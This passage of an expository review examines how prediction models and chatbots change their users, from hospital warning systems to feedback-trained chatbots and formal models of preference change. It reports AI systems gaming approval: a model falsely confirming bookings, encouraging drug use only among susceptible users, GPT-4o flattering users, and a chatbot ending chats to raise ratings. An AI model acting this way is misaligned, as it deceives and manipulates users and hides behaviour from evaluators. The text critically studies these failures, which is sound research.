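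Hospital records may already contain this effect. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, tested how well hemoglobin and age predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Low hemoglobin, which can be a sign of bleeding, did no better than chance, while age was a much stronger predictor. They argue that low hemoglobin looks uninformative because doctors treat its causes successfully. This is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that hemoglobin would be a weak predictor even without treatment. A hospital that chose its warning signs by accuracy alone might still rely on age, which no one can treat, and overlook bleeding.

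A drop in accuracy does not prove success either. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. The alerts changed what doctors did, but neither trial found that patients benefited. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent in the group without alerts.

To interpret a change in AUC, one needs to know whom doctors treated before. This table gives the result for each case in van Amsterdam and colleagues' two-group setup:

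| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row of the table and a successful infection warning in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to examine models that hospitals adopted without a proper trial. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and other changes in care can also affect the AUC. *Validation is not enough* reports that the calibration of clinical AI systems deteriorated earlier and more consistently than their discrimination after hospitals began using them. Monitoring calibration could therefore reveal a change sooner,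 but doctors would still have to find out whether the change helped or harmed patients.

### Measuring what a prediction does

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend trials that randomly give some hospitals or medical teams access to a model and then compare patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. An alternative is to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the predictions would be 70 percent either way for patients with slow-growing tumors, but 50 percent with treatment and 30 percent without it for the others, so the hospital would know whom to treat. Making these predictions requires data from randomized trials, or records complete enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

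*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a way to test, before anyone trains a model, whether predictions affect outcomes. Researchers assign high or low predictions at random and compare what happens. To detect a rise in bad outcomes from 30 to 35 percent, the paper's formula gives a sample of about 670 people per group, and for a rise from 30 to 31 percent, about 16,000. Studies of those sizes would detect the effect only about half the time, so a reliable study would need roughly twice as many people. The method also assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If a warning helped some people and harmed others equally, the test could miss both effects. Random predictions may be acceptable for traffic, but they are much harder to justify when a false prediction could deprive a patient of treatment.

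## Chatbots that adapt to their users

A chatbot can adapt to its users during training or during use. In training, a company collects users' ratings and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. Everyone then gets the adjusted model. During use, the model usually stays the same, but the service can give it a profile of the user or a summary of her earlier conversations, which changes its replies to her.

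Both kinds of adaptation can make a chatbot suit its users better, win their approval through flattery, or change what they want from a chatbot, and ratings may rise in all three cases.

### Training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of how training for approval can go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, repeating the process until ratings stopped rising.

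Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error, and the trained model falsely confirmed bookings or tried to talk users out of their trips. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs and gave it good ratings when it supported those urges, so the model learned to encourage them.

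The researchers had designed these users to reward bad replies, so it is not very surprising that training produced such replies. The more worrying result is that when only 2 percent of the therapy users were susceptible in this way, the trained model encouraged those users and behaved normally with the rest. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice, and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals. To get all 100, it has to tell the two kinds of user apart, which the trained model did from background information about each user. In the main version, this information implied that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared without that implication.

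Behavior aimed at so few people hardly affects average scores. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original. Safety measures also worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In the booking setting, the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

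In the therapy setting, each conversation had only one reply, so the model could not benefit from changing a user's preferences. It learned which replies each user already rewarded, and so adapted very closely to how she gave ratings but not to her interests. The experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful replies.

### Training on hearts from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on hearts, the "Love" reactions that Meta AI users can attach to replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as part of the reward for training the chatbot. They made three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million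 prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts became more common, and replies became more cheerful. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score, which estimates how expert annotators would judge the replies, fell.

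The version with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in consecutive replies. It learned this from the training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart because people often leave one when a conversation ends. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Ending conversations early could raise the score even if nobody liked the chatbot more, because the rate counts hearts per reply. If one conversation in 100 ends with a heart, 0.1 percent of replies get a heart when conversations average ten replies, and 0.125 percent do when they average eight, a gain of 25 percent. Shorter conversations could therefore account for part of the 28 percent gain.

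### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to flatter users or agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a new reward signal in training. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor more agreeable replies.

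Before release, automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the positive results and released the update on April 24 and 25. By that Sunday it had concluded the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

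This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake, not an experiment. OpenAI made several changes at once and does not report testing what each one did, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The A/B test's failure is easier to explain, because the test measured whether people liked the model at first, and apparently they did. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

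### Do people reward agreement?

People may not reward agreement as consistently as the GPT-4o episode suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three large collections of human judgments in which people had picked the best of two or more replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in a larger share of comparisons than it was less agreeable, but the difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

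The collections differed when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, an open website where members of the public vote, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which collects judgments from annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. How much a chatbot learns to flatter may therefore depend on whom a company asks and how. Ordinary thumbs-up ratings could reward agreement more than these collections do, because users giving them have usually seen only one reply, without a franker one to compare it with.

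Ratings of real conversations give more reason for concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. When users' judgments or actions seemed to have actually been distorted, ratings were well below average, perhaps because users had seen the consequences by then. But when their beliefs about reality seemed distorted, ratings were still above average. The comparison can't show that users liked these conversations because of the distortion, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

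### What a profile does to a model's replies

Training affects how a model responds to people in general, while a profile can change how the same model responds to one person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user.

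Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message, not just to extra text. When a long conversation about unrelated science and coding separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 2.4 points.

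The researchers wrote the messages to provoke flattery, so these figures do not estimate how often memory causes it in ordinary use. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Five days with and without memory

Tests of a chatbot's replies do not show how personalization affects the people who use it. In the Google DeepMind trial described earlier, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 people to one of three versions of a chatbot, which they talked with about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The memory version received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, the survey version received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and the unpersonalized version received neither.

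People rated both personalized versions as much better tailored to them, but their other ratings of the chatbot rose at similar rates in all three arms. The table shows the average rise per session, in points on the study's rating scales.

| Rating | Unpersonalized | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

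Ratings of competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, again with no significant difference between the arms. Since the ratings of closeness and usefulness rose about as fast when the chatbot remembered nothing, the increases were not a sign of personal fit. A company that had tested only the memory version would have seen both ratings rise each day and might have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was getting to know its users.

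After the first session, people in both personalized arms were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the unpersonalized arm. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. However, the memory version had nothing to remember in the first session and differed only in its instructions to personalize, so those instructions may have put people off, rather than the use of their personal information. Willingness to take advice then rose faster in the survey arm, but only about half of the gap had closed by the last session.

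People in the memory arm also revealed personal information at a faster-growing rate. The researchers counted these disclosures in the conversations and found an average of 3.34 in the memory arm and 3.04 in the unpersonalized arm, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The amount people reported disclosing did not differ between the arms. If the difference in counted disclosures is real, users may not notice that memory leads them to share more, and a questionnaire would not detect the increase.

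After the study, people in the survey arm were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the unpersonalized arm. This comfort had fallen in both arms other than the survey arm. On average, people became more accepting of others seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. But people in both personalized arms ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than people in the unpersonalized arm. Personalization seems to have slowed the growth in acceptance of this kind of advice-seeking, which chatbot use might be causing.

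The trial had no arm without AI, so the changes common to all three arms could come from the chatbot, from thinking about relationships for five days, or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Many of the differences between arms are also small, and the researchers tested a large number of outcomes, some without correcting for the number of tests.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

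In two laboratory experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human.

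The difference was large, but it may not come mainly from a growing attraction to AI. The published group sizes also give the share of each group that wanted an AI before the conversation:

| Conversation partner | Wanted an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Preference for AI hardly changed among people who talked to an AI, but fell by almost 17 points among people who talked to a human. Most of the gap could therefore come from people finding a human stranger better company than they had feared. But the wording of the two questions differed slightly, and no group went without a conversation, so the experiments can't show exactly how much each kind of conversation changed people's preferences.

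The human partners were strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. A friend or therapist might have done much better. Assignment was also not fully random, because the system moved people to the AI group if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes. It moved them before telling them whom they would talk to, which should limit the bias.

Expectations also affected ratings. People rated a conversation with an AI clearly above one with a human only if they had wanted an AI. Yet when Shi and colleagues scored the AI's messages with a language model, the messages were equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI. Two users can therefore give different ratings to a chatbot that serves them equally well.

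### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the beginning and end of the trial, people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues and could select both a chatbot and a human.

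| Assigned topic | Chose AI: start | Chose AI: end | Chose a human: start | Chose a human: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People in the non-personal arm used the same chatbot every day, and their preferences barely changed. Daily use alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people prefer an AI for personal matters. The content of the conversations seems to matter, although most people in every arm still chose a human.

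The starting levels are a problem for this comparison. Before the month began, the personal arm was already 11.4 points more favorable to AI than the non-personal arm, a gap about as large as the later rise. If each arm contained about a third of the participants, chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the two arms may have contained different kinds of people, perhaps because different people dropped out. The effect of topic remained when the researchers adjusted for starting preferences, and the gap grew over the month, whereas a gap due to chance would tend to shrink. But adjustment can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how quickly people warm to a chatbot.

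The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. It leaves out people who missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little, and they may have been the ones who liked it least. The trial also measured what people said they would do, and they may not have followed through. It varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much the chatbot knew about them, so it provides no evidence about personalization.

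### Learning that a service is good, and depending on it

A person who chooses a chatbot more often after using it may have learned that it is good, in which case her beliefs about it have become more accurate. Or she may have come to depend on it, meaning that using it has made her worse at managing without it or made the alternatives worse for her.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, talking to a friend helps Anna by 6 points. A chatbot would help her by 7, but she expects only 4. She tries it, finds that it helps more than she expected and switches, which leaves her a point better off. Talking to a friend also helps Beth by 6 points, but the chatbot helps her by only 5. She uses it anyway because it is always available, and she sees her friends less. After some months, she finds it harder to confide in them, and talking to a friend helps her by only 4. Beth now prefers the chatbot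 too, but she is a point worse off than before. In a survey of preferences like Shi and colleagues' month-long trial, Anna and Beth would give the same answers.

Taking the chatbot away would distinguish Anna from Beth, since Anna would still get 6 points from a friend and Beth would get 4. Because friendships also change for other reasons, researchers would need to compare such users with people randomly assigned never to have the chatbot. They could also give some people accurate information about the chatbot without letting them use it. If learning explains the change in preference, this information should have much the same effect as use. Records of how often people confide in friends would show whether the chatbot was replacing those conversations.

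The laboratory results fit learning fairly well, since five minutes is little time to become dependent. People who talked to an AI rated its emotional support about a point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who talked to a human found their partner 1.2 points less judgmental than expected. Both groups seem to have corrected their beliefs. The month-long results could reflect learning, dependence or both.

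Tests of single conversations can't show how a chatbot changes its users. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat a chatbot as an intervention and measure its effects on people over time. They point to existing questionnaires on compulsive use, emotional attachment and dependence. They also warn that long trials lose participants, and that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations.

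### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

If people want a chatbot only because they have learned that it is good, how much they want it should follow how much they like it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether wanting and liking can diverge. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of the same model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers set the warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a relationship with the user.

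In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because people had grown slightly tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. A company that chose between them after one session would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warmth.

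By contrast, signs of wanting increased. People's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. After the month, people who had used a warm version were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, but their sense that the chatbot understood them had declined.

To check these reports against behavior, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study, and 44 percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and on average people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones.

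Over the month, 23.0 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Participants were sorted into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, so small random changes would put some people in this one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that almost a quarter became dependent. The comparison between randomized arms is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one.

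Some of the sadness may also be ordinary attachment. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people can miss something that was good for them. However, the measures of well-being provide little evidence that the chatbot was good for them. After a month, people who had used warm versions had neither better nor worse emotional and social health than people who had used cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

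Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants' chatbots access to earlier conversations. As in the DeepMind trial, people noticed the memory, but it didn't affect their well-being or how much they liked the chatbot. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, though warmth had a larger effect on that impression. Warmth also made chatbots without memory seem more personalized, by 13 points out of 100, so users' sense that a chatbot knows them is another poor measure of fit.

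The separation of liking from wanting is evidence that learning is not the whole explanation, at least for warm chatbots. It is weaker evidence of dependence like Beth's, because people can feel sad when a conversation ends without coping any worse when the chatbot is gone. Testing whether they cope worse would require following people after they lose access and comparing them with people who never had it, as researchers did when they tested pupils without the AI tutors they had practiced with.

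## Which version of the user the system should serve

A woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. Even if researchers could measure what she wants now, what she wanted before, and how much of the change the assistant caused, they still wouldn't know which instruction the assistant should follow.

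Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on changing preferences with this example. They built a mathematical model of a system that can change the person it serves and used it to compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment counts. They found that each can either lead to influence that seems wrong or rule out influence that could be useful.

### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed *reward function*, which scores each step by the state of the world s, the system's action a, and the next state s′. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything in the user that affects how she scores the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). An action can change θ as well as s, so the system can change how the user scores its actions.

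Each step now has several possible scores, one for each version of the person. If a single policy gets the highest total from every version the person could become, designers don't have to choose between versions. If no policy does, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and designers have to choose which version's scores count. Scoring each step by the person's θ at that moment is one such choice, though it may look neutral.

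The model measures influence against a policy that always does nothing, under which θ follows its natural course. A policy influences the person if it changes which courses θ can follow or how probable they are. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best under it influences her. Influence in this sense is induced drift with inaction as the baseline, and it includes side effects.

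Inaction is harder to define for a feed, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The random recommender in the earlier simulations was another substitute for inaction.

### Eight objectives for one user

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

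| Version of Bob | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The situation is normatively ambiguous because the original Bob doesn't want to see such content even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist wants to keep seeing it even if he later stops being one. The next table gives the totals over three steps under each of the eight objectives, for a Bob who starts with his original views. Mixing the two actions never does better.

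| Objective | Whose scores count | Never show | Always show | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 | Converts him |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Converts him |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shift | Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
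| Constrained | Bob as he is at each step, but the system may not alter his natural course | 30 | Not allowed | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, counting only the next step | 10 | −100 | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One version that the designers choose | 30 (original) or −300 (conspiracy theorist) | −300 (original) or 300 (conspiracy theorist) | Depends on their choice |
| Pareto | Both versions, each of whom must like the result at least as much as inaction | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Leaves him alone |

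With real-time scoring, converting Bob loses the system 100 points at the first step and gains it 100 at each of the next two. If there were only two steps, converting him would earn 0 and leaving him alone would earn 20, so the system would leave him alone. With final scoring, it would convert him even if there were only one step, because only his new preferences would count.

Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time scoring objective to training a recommender to maximize total engagement, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. They compare the final scoring objective to training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies, because a reply can change the opinion of the person who then rates it.

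The initial and myopic objectives protect Bob only because he starts with his original views. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, both objectives would lead the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, since he would probably say he wanted to continue.

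The constrained objective prevents all influence, so it would also stop a tutor from making a pupil want to learn more. The Pareto objective is less strict. Among the policies that every version of the user likes at least as much as inaction, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. A tutor could pass this test if the pupil wanted to learn fractions beforehand and was glad afterward. But the more the versions disagree, the more likely inaction is to be the only policy that passes.

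### The same scores with a different meaning

In another of the paper's examples, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. After a nudge, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories.

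Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the scores and how they change can permit one and forbid the other. Better measurement might reveal a difference, such as Bob especially hating being manipulated, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant and express it as rewards. Their model also can't directly represent what people think about changes in their own preferences, such as the wish to like mushrooms in the earlier example. That information could help distinguish Bob from Diana.

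Real-time scoring favors converting Bob because doing so loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step. He may really be better off if the scores are right and a point means the same to both versions of him. But suppose a person's original self gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, while her changed self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, a system that influences her twice and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points in real time, while one that never influences her earns 15. Similarly, a service could raise its average rating by turning its users into people who rate everything highly.

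### A poet who hates poetry

Carroll and colleagues show that a system serving a person's original preferences can still have a reason to change them. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it and would score each further step of that life at −10.

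An assistant with the initial objective pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because the original Derek scores that life highly. It changes his preferences in order to satisfy his original ones. The natural-shift objective gives the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. With the real-time objective, the assistant leaves him alone. So the initial objective protects Bob but fails Derek, and the real-time objective does the reverse. The constrained and Pareto objectives avoid both failures, but only by having the system do nothing in each case.

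The assistant may wrong Derek, but this is less clear than it is with Bob. The example adapts a case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses whether a past desire can still give someone a reason to act. Some desires apply only as long as the person still has them. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. An ambition to be a poet may not have that condition, and Derek's explicitly doesn't depend on his being happy. Respecting his ambition may then require some encouragement, but keeping him at his desk for years after he has lost the desire is much harder to defend.

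An assistant could check Derek's preferences again at every step and plan according to the latest ones. It would still push him into poetry at first, but it would stop encouraging him once he disliked it. Carroll and colleagues report that Parfit also rejected the idea that a person could judge her life as a whole from outside time, because she always judges it from some particular moment.

### How the horizon affects influence

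Designers could try to avoid these choices by limiting how far ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of a longer horizon. It lets the system discover kinds of influence that take many steps. It gives the gains from changing someone more time to outweigh the initial losses, as with Bob, whose conversion becomes worthwhile at three steps. And it can reveal drawbacks of influence that a system with a shorter horizon would miss. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less.

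All three effects appear in one of the paper's numerical examples. The system earns 1 point per step for leaving a user alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Her preferences don't change until after the first step, so a system with a horizon of one step can't exploit the change.

| Horizon in steps | Total without influence | Total with influence |
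|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the user is the better policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to influence the user.

The paper's Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence under real-time scoring. It covers a person with two possible reward functions in a finite world without chance, where the system can irreversibly change her from one to the other. Suppose that, in the long run, the changed person would give a higher average score per step than the original person would under any policy that left her unchanged. Then every best policy changes her if the horizon is long enough.

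The system loses points only once when it changes her, so the loss doesn't matter in the long run. If the change loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the system recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be in practice, and it doesn't apply if the gains from influence fade, as they do in the table.

Several kinds of influence can also be possible at once, so a platform that lengthens its horizon to discourage clickbait might make it profitable to encourage compulsive use. A system with a short horizon may end up acting as if it had a longer one. Carroll and colleagues note that in 2016 YouTube trained its recommender to choose each video by the watch time it would lead to in the whole session. The recommender didn't plan its later choices, but the watch time partly depended on them. Carroll and colleagues argue that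 repeatedly retraining such a system should eventually produce the same policy as planning ahead.

### Removing the incentive without stopping the change

Another approach keeps the same horizon but changes what counts as a reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate" states, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to specify what would be good and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A path-specific objective excludes any effect that an action has on the reward by changing the delicate state. To calculate the remaining effects, the designers score each action as if that state had developed as it would under some default action or policy.

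In their illustration, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the program can push him into a river. An ordinary program pushes him in and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the program scores the short path as if he were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

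In the earlier music service, items at 0.9 earned two points per unit of match and items at 0.3 earned one. If the designers score every item as if the listener's taste stayed at 0.3, the service no longer gains by shifting her taste. Items at 0.9 then score 0.8 and items at 0.3 score 1, so the service plays items at 0.3 and her taste stays there. But this method doesn't always prevent a shift. If items at 0.9 earned three points per unit of match, they would score 1.2 even with her taste fixed at 0.3 in the scoring, so the service would play them and her taste would move to 0.9.

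Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Three versions of their method slowed the drift in users' interests and were about as accurate as ordinary training. But the drift continued because seeing a topic still increased users' interest in it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift.

The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences from many sources. The experiment on X is some evidence against relying on this, since the ranked feed changed opinions on current issues within weeks, although nobody showed that the algorithm had an incentive to change them. Designers also have to estimate what the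 person would have been like under the default. Beyond a single step, they can't determine the path-specific effect from experiments alone and need a simulation or further assumptions.

### Approval before and after the change

Philosophers have proposed other ways to judge a change in someone's preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses *adaptive preferences*, which adjust to what is available without the person intending it. A listener whose music service never plays acoustic music might stop wanting to hear it. Her satisfaction with the service would be real, but it would be poor evidence that the service suited her.

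L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) argued that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterward. Diana's nudge passes this test, but so does Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues report that Richard Pettigrew objected to the test in 2022 because a nudge can manipulate people into approving of it. He proposed requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. The Pareto objective extends this idea to a system that acts over many steps.

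Bob's conversion fails Pettigrew's test because the original Bob objects. Diana's nudge could pass, even though she doesn't want it when she is tired, because Pettigrew distinguishes what a person values at one moment from an overall judgment that also gives weight to what she values at other times. If tired Diana wants only to stay on the couch but still agrees, all things considered, that the trainer should get her up, the test would allow the nudge. To use this distinction, the system would have to ask for her overall judgment and not just her current wishes.

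In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argued that a person should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. A simple version for Bob gives a fixed weight w to the conspiracy theorist and the rest to the original. Over three steps, the totals are:

never show: 30 × (1 − w) − 300 × w

always show: −300 × (1 − w) + 300 × w

The second total is higher when w is more than about 0.35. Equal weights would therefore favor converting Bob, and anyone who objects to that has to object to the weights. Pettigrew's approach did not convince Paul, who had argued that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Carroll and colleagues consider the approach a significant step forward but point out that someone who revised the weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans.

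Nora Ammann asks which changes in people's values are legitimate, and calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Comparing Bob and Diana suggests that answering this requires knowing how the change came about, not just the scores before and after. It might matter whether the system showed Bob false claims, whether Diana could turn off the trainer, and whether either of them knew what the system was doing.

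### What anchoring to the past can cost

Designers who worry about manipulation may want a system to serve the preferences a person had before it could affect them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a drawback of this approach. Each simulated person has a set of values and an assistant that keeps an estimate of them. The person gradually adapts to a changing social environment, while the assistant pulls her toward its estimate, which is always slightly out of date. She does best when her values match what the environment currently requires.

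If the environment changes at a steady speed v, one person's values eventually trail behind it by a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here w is how quickly the person adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. This table uses a speed of 0.002 and a w of 0.05, the default values in the paper's simulations:

| Pull (α) | Updating (λ) | Person's lag behind the environment | Gap between person and assistant's estimate |
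|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

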